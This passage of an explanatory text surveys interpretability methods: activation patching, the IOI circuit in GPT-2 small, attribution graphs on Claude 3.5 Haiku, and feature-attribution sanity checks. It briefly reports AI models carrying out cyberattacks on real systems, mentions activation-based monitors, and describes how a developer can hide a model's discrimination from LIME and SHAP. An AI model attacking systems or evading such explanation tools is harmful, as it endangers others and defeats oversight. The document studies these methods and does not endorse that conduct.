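Few researchers would claim that a label is a complete explanation, but labels can fairly be seen as parts of one. OpenAI says it aims to explain whole circuits, in which many units work together. The earlier end-to-end account of the review "good long" would have been much harder to follow if it had listed activations and weights without saying what h1, h2 and h3 respond to. A label can become useful with little extra information, as Mu and Andreas showed when they predicted an error from the label of the "nobody" neuron and its outgoing weights.

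This is a good reason to label units, but it makes the accuracy of the labels more important. Suppose an explanation relies on five neurons, and each activates on 64% of the inputs that match its description, the average that Huang and colleagues found for some of GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions. If the failures were independent, all five neurons would behave as described on only about 11% of the inputs that match all five descriptions. Better labels would raise that figure, but they wouldn't show how the units are connected. To find the connections, researchers have to change some units and follow the effects through the network.

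## Interventions and circuits: tracing a prediction from input to output

To explain a prediction, researchers have to intervene while the network is making it. Ablation and amnesic probing do this, but they only remove components or information. Activation patching instead replaces an activation with the one the same network computed for a different input. If the two inputs differ by one word, researchers can identify which components carry that word's effect to the output.

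### Patching the toy classifier

Here is how one would use activation patching to find out why the toy classifier treats "good" and "not good" differently:

1. Run the network on "good" and record its activations.
2. Run it on "not good", but overwrite one activation with the value recorded for "good".
3. Let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the result with the ordinary output for "not good".

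The table also covers the opposite direction, in which activations from "not good" go into the run on "good".

| Run on | Copied from the other run | h1 | h2 | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | nothing | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | negative |
| "not good" | h1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | negative |
| "not good" | h2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | negative |
| "not good" | h1 and h2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | positive |
| "good" | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | positive |
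| "good" | h1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | negative |
| "good" | h2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | negative |
| "good" | h1 and h2 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | negative |

Suppose a model gives a positive label only when neuron h1 is on and neuron h2 is off, and a researcher patches one neuron at a time and looks only at the label. For "good", both conditions are met, so patching either neuron flips the label, and each seems to determine it alone. For "not good", neither condition is met, so patching one neuron leaves the label unchanged, and neither seems to matter. Single-component tests can therefore mislead in either direction, depending on the starting input.

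The scores are less misleading than the labels, since copying either neuron into "not good" raises the score by 2. Causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues brought to language models in 2020, gives this quantity a name. Let s(x, h) be the output when the input is x and some component is held at the value h, and let h(x) be the value that the component normally takes on x. Changing the input from x to x′ then has three effects:

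```
total effect    = s(x', h(x')) - s(x, h(x))
indirect effect = s(x,  h(x')) - s(x, h(x))
direct effect   = s(x', h(x))  - s(x, h(x))
```

Activation patching measures the indirect effect, which is the change in the score when the input stays the same and only the component behaves as if the input had changed. With x = "not good", x′ = "good" and h1 as the component, the total effect is 1.5 − (−2.5) = 4 and the indirect effect is −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2. The direct effect, meaning the effect that doesn't pass through h1, is also 2, and all of it passes through h2. The two neurons' indirect effects add up to the total here because the score is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, but in a deeper network they usually don't.

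Patching also distinguishes the three networks, even though they assign the same label to every input. In the toy classifier, flipping "not good" to positive requires copying both neurons. In Model B, copying h1 is enough. In Model C, copying h1 has no effect and copying h2 flips the label, even though Model C's scores are identical to the toy classifier's on every input.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

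The toy classifier has two neurons worth patching, so one can try every combination. For a language model, researchers need a strategy for finding the parts that matter. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out some behaviour. The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI).

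GPT-2 small represents each token of the text as a list of numbers, which it updates in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one, and the results determine which tokens it copies some information from.

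Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences built from templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for GPT-2 small on the task, 79.7%, probably because the right name there had to outscore every other word, not only the other name. The logit difference cancels out whatever raises both names' scores equally, so a circuit found with it explains why the model scores "Mary" above "John" but not why it produces a name at all.

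To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with a refinement of activation patching that they call path patching. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component. Path patching isolates the connection from one head to one receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy in which three unrelated names replace "Mary", "John" and "John". Record both runs.
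2. Run the original again with the chosen head's output taken from the three-name run. Hold all other heads at their original values, and note what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original once more, giving the receiver that altered value, and let everything after it respond normally.

If the logit difference drops, the receiver depended on that head for information about the names. When the receiver was the model's final output, only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Wang and colleagues then made those heads the receivers, looked for the heads that influenced them, and repeated the process until they had worked back to the names. They ended up with 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups.

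| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| previous token heads | 2 | at the word after the first "John", record which word came before |
| duplicate token heads | 3 | at the second "John", look back at the first one and signal that the name is repeated |
| induction heads | 4 | at the second "John", send a similar signal, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | at the last word, pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
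| name mover heads | 3 | at the last word, look at the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| negative name mover heads | 2 | lower the score of the name they look at |
| backup name mover heads | 8 | mostly take over the copying if the name movers are disabled |

The S stands for "subject". More than one experiment supports each role. For example, to check that the name movers copy names in general, the researchers calculated what these heads would output if they attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

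The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser extent, which name it was. The researchers patched these heads with their outputs from sentences in which the first two names had swapped places. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". When they used sentences with different names in the original positions, it fell only to 2.45.

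### How good is the circuit?

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by switching off heads and measuring the average logit difference F. They didn't set the heads to 0, because later components may depend on a head's usual level of activity. They replaced each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences, which keeps the information that a name belongs in this place but removes the information about which name is repeated. If M is the whole model, C the circuit, K a set of heads in the circuit and v a single head, the three tests are:

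```
faithfulness:  |F(M) - F(C)|              should be small
completeness:  |F(C without K) - F(M without K)|

should be small for every K
minimality:    |F(C without K and v) - F(C without K)|

should be large for each v and some K
```

"Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere because it compares only the circuit's performance with the model's. The circuit achieved 87% of the model's average logit difference, a gap of 0.46.

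A simplified circuit with half as many heads, leaving out the backup and negative heads, did even better by this measure, with a gap of 0.1. Reproducing the output is evidently not enough to show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. The simplified circuit omits the backup heads, but when the researchers disabled all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5% because these heads took over. They suspect that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Someone who tested the name movers only by removing them would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

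The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model and checking whether the two still behave alike. The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets one head at a time. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the sets responsible were mostly mixtures of heads with no obvious meaning. The circuit did better on minimality. Removing any one of its heads changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference in at least one situation, though 1% is a low threshold.

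Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model picks the right name by detecting which one is repeated, then repeating both should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. Unlike an ordinary attack, this method comes with an account of the mechanism behind its adversarial examples. Still, the researchers admit that people could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do in the longer sentences.

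This is about as close as research on a language model had come to an end-to-end explanation by 2022. It traces a definite output, the preference for one name, from the names in the prompt to the final scores, and interventions support each link. It also meets the two criteria of Barez and colleagues, looking inside the model and intervening on it. But it covers only the attention heads. Disabling all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role for later work. They also could not explain what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend.

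Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Others have automated the search, mostly with activation patching or approximations to it. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes these methods as often slow and inexact. Its alternative uses equations to calculate each component's contribution, then prunes the components that contribute little. Automation speeds up finding the heads, but people still have to work out what the heads do.

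### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLPs each do many unrelated jobs, so a diagram of heads can only be a coarse description. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that MLPs are also hard to trace through, because a meaningful feature, such as one from a sparse autoencoder, usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They use a transcoder, a network that approximates an MLP's output from its input using features that are mostly inactive.

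Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea at Anthropic. Their cross-layer transcoder reads the model's running list of numbers x at each layer ℓ and computes features a. It then uses the features from that layer and all earlier ones to imitate the MLP's output y:

```
features:        a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)
imitated output: y'_ℓ = sum over k ≤ ℓ of W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k
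```

JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that outputs 0 until its input passes a threshold. Putting the imitations in place of the real MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest version had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a test set. (The set included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the easy ones were left out.)

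A stand-in that is wrong half the time would be a poor basis for explaining predictions. The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt separately. They add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the real MLP, and they fix the attention patterns (how much each head looks at each token) at the values they had in the original model. This corrected version, the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Its features also affect one another linearly, up to their activation thresholds, so the influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is simply

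A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w is the weight between the two. An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows leading from the words of the prompt, through the active features, to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph and group similar features by hand.

### How Dallas leads to Austin

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have derived Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or it might have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

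The graph contained both a longer route and a shortcut, and both contributed to the prediction "Austin". On the longer route, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". The word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals, and these combined with the "Texas" features to promote "Austin".

Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the ones that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model answer with something other than a capital.

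They then ran the same prompt with "Dallas" replaced by "Oakland" and identified the corresponding "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is activation patching applied to features instead of neurons or heads. The result is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap should not lead a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin to name the capital of California.

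### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from judgement rather than measurement, that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is the error terms, which keep the graph's output correct but which nobody can interpret. They have no incoming arrows, so the trace stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues measure their effect with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, is the share of the input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. A representative graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Error terms can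 dominate the graph on unusual prompts. When somebody disguised a request for malware with odd capital letters and misspellings, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the refusal couldn't be traced to its source.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, an attribution graph also can't explain why heads attend where they do. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is how the model came to attend to that token. The IOI circuit is largely about where heads attend, so an attribution graph would miss much of it. Wang and colleagues made nearly the opposite omission, tracing attention but leaving out the MLPs, so neither method covers the whole computation.

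Attribution graphs also show only active features, which can be a problem even in a very small network. For "not good", the toy classifier's graph would have arrows from both words to h2 and from h2 to the score, with a contribution of −2. It would omit h1 because h1 is off, but setting h2 to 0 showed that the label is negative because h1 is off. Lindsey and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features that promote declining to answer are active by default and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining why the model answers a question about somebody therefore requires identifying the inactive features, which they did by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

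The local replacement model has the same output as the original but may compute it differently, just as Model C does with the toy classifier. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were more accurate on individual connections, where their estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. A graph is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses, and most of the evidence comes from interventions on the original model.

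### Several circuits for one behaviour

The harder objection to circuits is that a network may contain many that perform the same computation. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues mentioned earlier, one network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). They removed parts of it in every possible combination and found 85 different circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. When they interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

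They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and using a form of activation patching to look for it in the network. A match counted as perfect if swapping activations always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. So causal evidence does not by itself guarantee a unique explanation.

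We can see a mild version of this in the toy classifier. The circuit of h1 alone reproduces every label, and so does the circuit of h1 and h2. Stricter tests distinguish the two, because their scores differ and so do their patching results. Copying h1 into "not good" flips the label only if h2 is missing. Méloux and colleagues agree that stricter tests are one way to address the problem, and suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. They are sceptical that choosing the simplest circuit would solve it, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different explanation.

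Their networks were extremely small, but within the range they could test, ambiguity increased with size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, which is somewhat reassuring because language models learn many. The researchers concede that large models may differ, but say that somebody would have to show why.

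Another reply is that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but less satisfying as an answer to why the model gave a particular output, because two incompatible accounts of the same computation can't both describe what happened.

### Activations that no input produces

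Patching can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. When one copies h1 from "good" into the toy classifier's run on "not good", both h1 and h2 are 1. The resulting score of −0.5 follows from the weights, but no review produces this combination, because h1 requires "not" to be absent and h2 requires it to be present. Copying h2 instead turns both neurons off, which also happens in any review without "good".

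An unnatural state does no harm in the toy classifier, but it can be misleading in other networks. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute that began when Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate "dormant pathways". For example, suppose that neuron u is 1 when a review contains "good" but has no outgoing connections, while neuron v would raise the score but is 0 on every input. Neither neuron normally affects the score. If we patch the direction midway between them, u + v, by copying its value from a review with "good" into one without, u and v each increase by 0.5, and the increase in v raises the score. The patch makes it look as though this direction normally carries information about "good" to the output, although it doesn't.

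Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations found by patching directions can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. But the objection seems right when the aim is to explain an actual prediction, because the intervention has created the pathway it appears to reveal. It helps to patch between closely matched inputs, as Wang and colleagues did, and to check that the component varies in ordinary use and has a real connection to the output. The feature experiments are more prone to this problem because they often set features to negative multiples of their normal values.

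### From one prompt to others

An attribution graph explains a model's output on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates somewhere, and warn that the cases are a biased sample because their tools can detect only some mechanisms. For instance, when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, they found features for the rhyme word active before the line began, which suggests planning. But they found such features in only about half the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or the transcoder had missed the planning.

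Features can also be too specific to support a general account. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that the model completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so the model had several narrower features for producing that word rather than a general one.

Arithmetic is an encouraging exception, because researchers can check every case. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit along one path and the approximate size of the sum along others, then combines them. Ameisen and colleagues examined all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found the same kinds of features connected in the same general way. Few behaviours have so few possible inputs. Even here, the researchers first mislabelled some features when they relied on examples of ordinary text. They labelled one feature "a sum ending in 5" when it actually represented "a 6 plus a 9".

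### Newer tools and tests

Anthropic, which introduced attribution graphs, released an open-source library for generating them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a more radical proposal. Cammarata argues that neurons in large models are much easier to interpret than most researchers believed. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron) had one main function. If this finding is confirmed, researchers could build circuits from the model's own neurons, without a replacement model or its error terms. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, which ranged from talk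 of a historic breakthrough to interpretability researchers calling the work "fine". Mowshowitz considers it important but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon.

Researchers now use language models as agents that look for circuits. A natural test is whether an agent can recover a known circuit, but an agent may pass by recalling the literature without analysing the model. In a response included in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit with the main groups of heads and roughly the right roles. But it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, and it gets one of the two main induction heads wrong, which looks like an imperfect memory of the literature. Public challenge sets have the same contamination problem.

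Researchers also have no agreed standard for evaluating a circuit. Wang and colleagues used three tests, Ameisen and colleagues mostly introduced their own, and Méloux and colleagues showed that more than one explanation can pass some common tests. Barez and colleagues respond with a unified framework that evaluates claims about mechanisms along five dimensions.

### Retreat from the complete account

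The laboratories that invested most in tracing mechanisms have since become less ambitious about it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole models and would concentrate on solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. Arthur Conmy, a co-author, had also worked on the IOI circuit.

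Anthropic's team followed a year later. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Full understanding has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

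There were other reasons besides difficulty. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Anthropic has also had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems, and investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. They need to explain a particular action quickly, so a partial account may be more useful than a complete one that arrives too late.

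Some researchers still think the complete account is worth pursuing. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest available tests. One such test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with others that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the model still performs as well. On this view, a score of zero is a reason to work towards harder tests step by step, but it also discourages people from using them because they don't like to publish such a result.

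Anthropic's team has found it easier to translate a model's internal activity into text. The company already runs monitors based on such translations in production, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

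## Whether feature attributions and models' own accounts explain predictions

Tracing a prediction through a circuit takes a lot of expert work and access to the model's activations, so people who want to know why a model gave an answer usually use easier methods. Some compute a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score that supposedly measures its contribution to the prediction. Others read the reasons that a language model writes before it answers. Both methods are about a particular prediction, so they meet the first of the three requirements. Whether they also rest on causal evidence and connect input to output depends on the method.

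### How attribution methods score a word

The simplest method is to delete a word and see what happens. If f(y | x) is the probability of the predicted label y for the input x, and x₋ᵢ is the same input without word i, the leave-one-out score is

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ).

Scoring each word by removing it takes an extra run of the model for every word. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes an approximation that needs only one forward and one backward pass. These give the gradient of the output with respect to each word's embedding, and the word's score is the dot product of that gradient and the embedding. In the paper's experiments, the approximation selected the same words for removal as the exact calculation.

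A gradient describes the slope only at the input. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline, such as an empty review, to the input. LIME deletes random sets of words and records the model's output for each altered text. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to texts close to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores.

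Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. In this case, the players are the words. Let F be the set of all words in the input, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the words in S are present. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The last bracket is what word i adds when the words in S are already there. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those words come before i. So the Shapley value is the word's average contribution over every order of adding the words. A review of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so software such as SHAP estimates the average.

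### Scores for "not good"

The baseline is an empty review, which the toy classifier scores at −0.5. Adding "good" first raises the score by 2, and adding "not" then lowers it by 4. In the other order, adding "not" changes nothing, and adding "good" then lowers the score by 2. Averaged over the two orders, "good" contributes (2 − 2)/2 = 0 and "not" contributes (−4 + 0)/2 = −2.

The table compares four methods applied to the score s. Each cell gives the value for "good", then the value for "not". As before, the slope of a ReLU at its bend counts as 0.

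| Method | Toy classifier | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | −2, −4 | 0, −2 | −2, −4 |
| gradient | −2, −2 | 0, 0 | −2, −4 |
| integrated gradients | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Shapley values | 0, −2 | 1, −1 | 0, −2 |

All four methods distinguish the toy classifier from Model B, but a count of correct labels can't. The attributions can distinguish them because they use the scores.

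But the methods disagree about whether "good" lowers the toy classifier's score for "not good". Leave-one-out gives "good" −2, because deleting it would raise the score by 2. Its Shapley value is 0, because adding "good" raises the score in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also give different results, even though both divide the same total, the −2 change in score from the empty review to "not good".

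The Shapley value of "not" also hides a condition. In the toy classifier, "not" lowers the score by 4 if "good" is present and has no effect otherwise, so it never lowers the score by 2, the amount its Shapley value gives. LIME has the same problem. If it weights all four combinations of the two words equally, its coefficients are also 0 for "good" and −2 for "not", and its linear model misses each of the four scores by 1 point.

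One can recover the condition by scoring the pair of words as well as each word. The interaction is s(both) − s("good") − s("not") + s(neither), which is −4 for the toy classifier and −2 for Model B. Lyu and colleagues list such feature interactions among the units in which an explanation can be expressed, so this is a fair reply to the complaint about single words. It doesn't help with the neurons, though. Model C's interaction is also −4, and nothing in any of these numbers reveals h1 or h2. (Gradients and integrated gradients do give Model C different scores, but only because they use the model's behaviour on fractional inputs, such as half a "good", which no review contains.)

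Leave-one-out and Shapley values rest on causal evidence, since computing them involves changing the input and observing the output. But they don't meet the requirement that an explanation connect the input to the output through what the model computed.

### Maps that ignore the model

A more basic problem with some attribution methods is that their scores barely depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this with two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, which destroys a network's ability to classify. At each stage they compared the map of important pixels with the original. In the second, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the real labels.

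Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the activations and gradients of a late layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomised, and still showed a crisp outline of the object. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which has no access to the model, also draws crisp outlines. People who judged the maps by eye could easily have concluded that the network was using the right part of the image.

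Binder and colleagues replied in 2023 that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. A map of pure noise passes easily, because it never resembles the original map. They also showed that strong activations in the lower layers tend to still contribute strongly to the output after the upper layers are randomised, so even a good method's map should change only partly. These objections make a pass weak evidence for a method, but they don't justify using a method whose maps stay nearly the same when the upper layers are randomised.

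### Impossibility results

Passing sanity checks doesn't guarantee that the scores answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

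Suppose somebody uses such scores to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise the model's output. If the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, every decision rule based on the scores satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed rate of recognising models that behave in this way, and specificity is its guaranteed rate of recognising models that don't. For a coin toss, the two rates add up to 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove similar results for finding features that a model shouldn't rely on and for advising people how to change a decision.

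A fourth network, Model D, shows how such a failure arises. Its score is s = −2n − 0.5, so it ignores "good" and labels every review negative. For "not good", its Shapley values are 0 for "good" and −2 for "not", the same as the toy classifier's. But deleting "good" raises the toy classifier's score by 2 points and doesn't change Model D's. The Shapley values don't distinguish the two models because they average each word's effect at "not good" with its effect at the baseline, and different pairs of effects can have the same average.

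The theorems don't rule out that this is a worst case and that the networks people actually train may be better behaved. But anyone who relies on that needs evidence about the networks in question, which the scores don't provide. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on the inputs that bear on it, for example deleting "good" to see how the prediction changes.

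### Deleting the unimportant words

Feng and colleagues looked at the words with the lowest attribution scores rather than the highest. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word and recomputes the scores for as long as the model's answer stays the same. The words that remain should be the ones that mattered. To find the shortest version, they also used a beam search that could delete any of the few lowest-scoring words at each step.

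They applied this to questions about text passages, questions about pictures, and the hypotheses of SNLI pairs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words for questions about text, 2.30 for questions about pictures, and 1.50 for SNLI hypotheses.

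Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. The models' accuracy on both versions is 100% by construction.

| Task | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| questions about text (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
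| questions about pictures | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The workers had little preference between the reduced inputs and inputs with the same number of words removed at random.

This could count against the attribution methods or against the models. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the word with the lowest score was "Broncos", even though the passage describes two teams. Feng and colleagues rightly blame the model here, since it stayed confident without the word. The low score correctly shows that the model neglected a word it should have used. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, accuracy hardly changed, and the average length of reduced questions about text grew from 2.27 words to 4.97.

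Another finding by Feng and colleagues does count against the scores. In one question, deleting one supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. They explain that a heatmap, which shows the scores as shades of colour, suggests that the model adds up separate contributions from the words. This is misleading if the model combines them non-linearly.

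The toy classifier shows that a strange reduction need not be a fault in either. Reducing "not good" removes "good" first, because that changes the score less, and then "not", because the label stays negative without it. This leaves an empty review with the original label. The classifier is working as designed. It labels reviews negative by default, so part of the reason for the label is something missing from the review, which can't be shown by highlighting words.

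### The attention dispute

Text classifiers of the late 2010s often had an attention layer, which gave each word a weight and combined the words' representations in those proportions. The weights added up to 1 and looked like ready-made importance scores. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that the weights correlated only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores. They also searched, input by input, for very different weights α̃ that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

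maximise JSD(α̃, α̂) subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α̂)) ≤ ε.

Here α̂ is the model's original set of weights, JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two sets of weights are, and TVD (total variation distance) measures the change in the predicted probabilities ŷ. For text classification, ε was 0.01. Jain and Wallace often found such weights. For one negative film review, the prediction was the same whether the model used its original weights, which were mainly on "waste", or the alternative weights, which emphasised "was".

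Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a model computes its attention weights from the input, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Weights chosen separately for each input don't belong to any model, they argued, so they aren't an alternative explanation of what the original model did. They added that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

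They also proposed their own tests, one of which fixed the attention weights so that every word counted equally. This lowered the F1 score by less than a point on a news classification task, so attention could explain little there, but by about 7 points on a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records. In another test, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, then transferred the original and alternative weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. The original weights helped this network and the alternative ones mostly worked worse, which suggests that the original weights contained information about the words.

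Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection resembles the objection to patches that put a network into a state no input would produce, and it is equally strong. It shows that Jain and Wallace hadn't refuted attention as an explanation, but it doesn't show that attention is one. An attention weight measures how much the model took from a word at one step, not what later steps did with it. The circuit for "Mary" and "John" contains heads that attend to a name and then lower its score, so a large weight can accompany a negative contribution.

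### No agreed test

Barez and colleagues note that the argument about attention echoed earlier ones about saliency maps. These arguments recur partly because researchers still lack a standard measure of faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues found that papers testing faithfulness typically use a single method, sometimes based on doubtful assumptions, and that their results are often incompatible.

Two popular measures from DeYoung and colleagues (2020) are how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are deleted, and how well it holds up when only those words are kept. Input reduction shows a weakness in the second measure, because a model can stay confident on a meaningless fragment. If that measure considered only the label, an explanation that highlighted no words would pass for the toy classifier's label on "not good".

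Deletion also produces texts unlike any the model normally receives, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues on hiding a model's reliance on race or gender. The developer builds a classifier that discriminates on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. The resulting scores make the model look harmless because their causal evidence comes only from the artificial inputs.

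By 2025 much of the work on faithfulness had moved to language models' written reasoning, where the same disagreement between measures soon appeared.

### Reasons that a model writes itself

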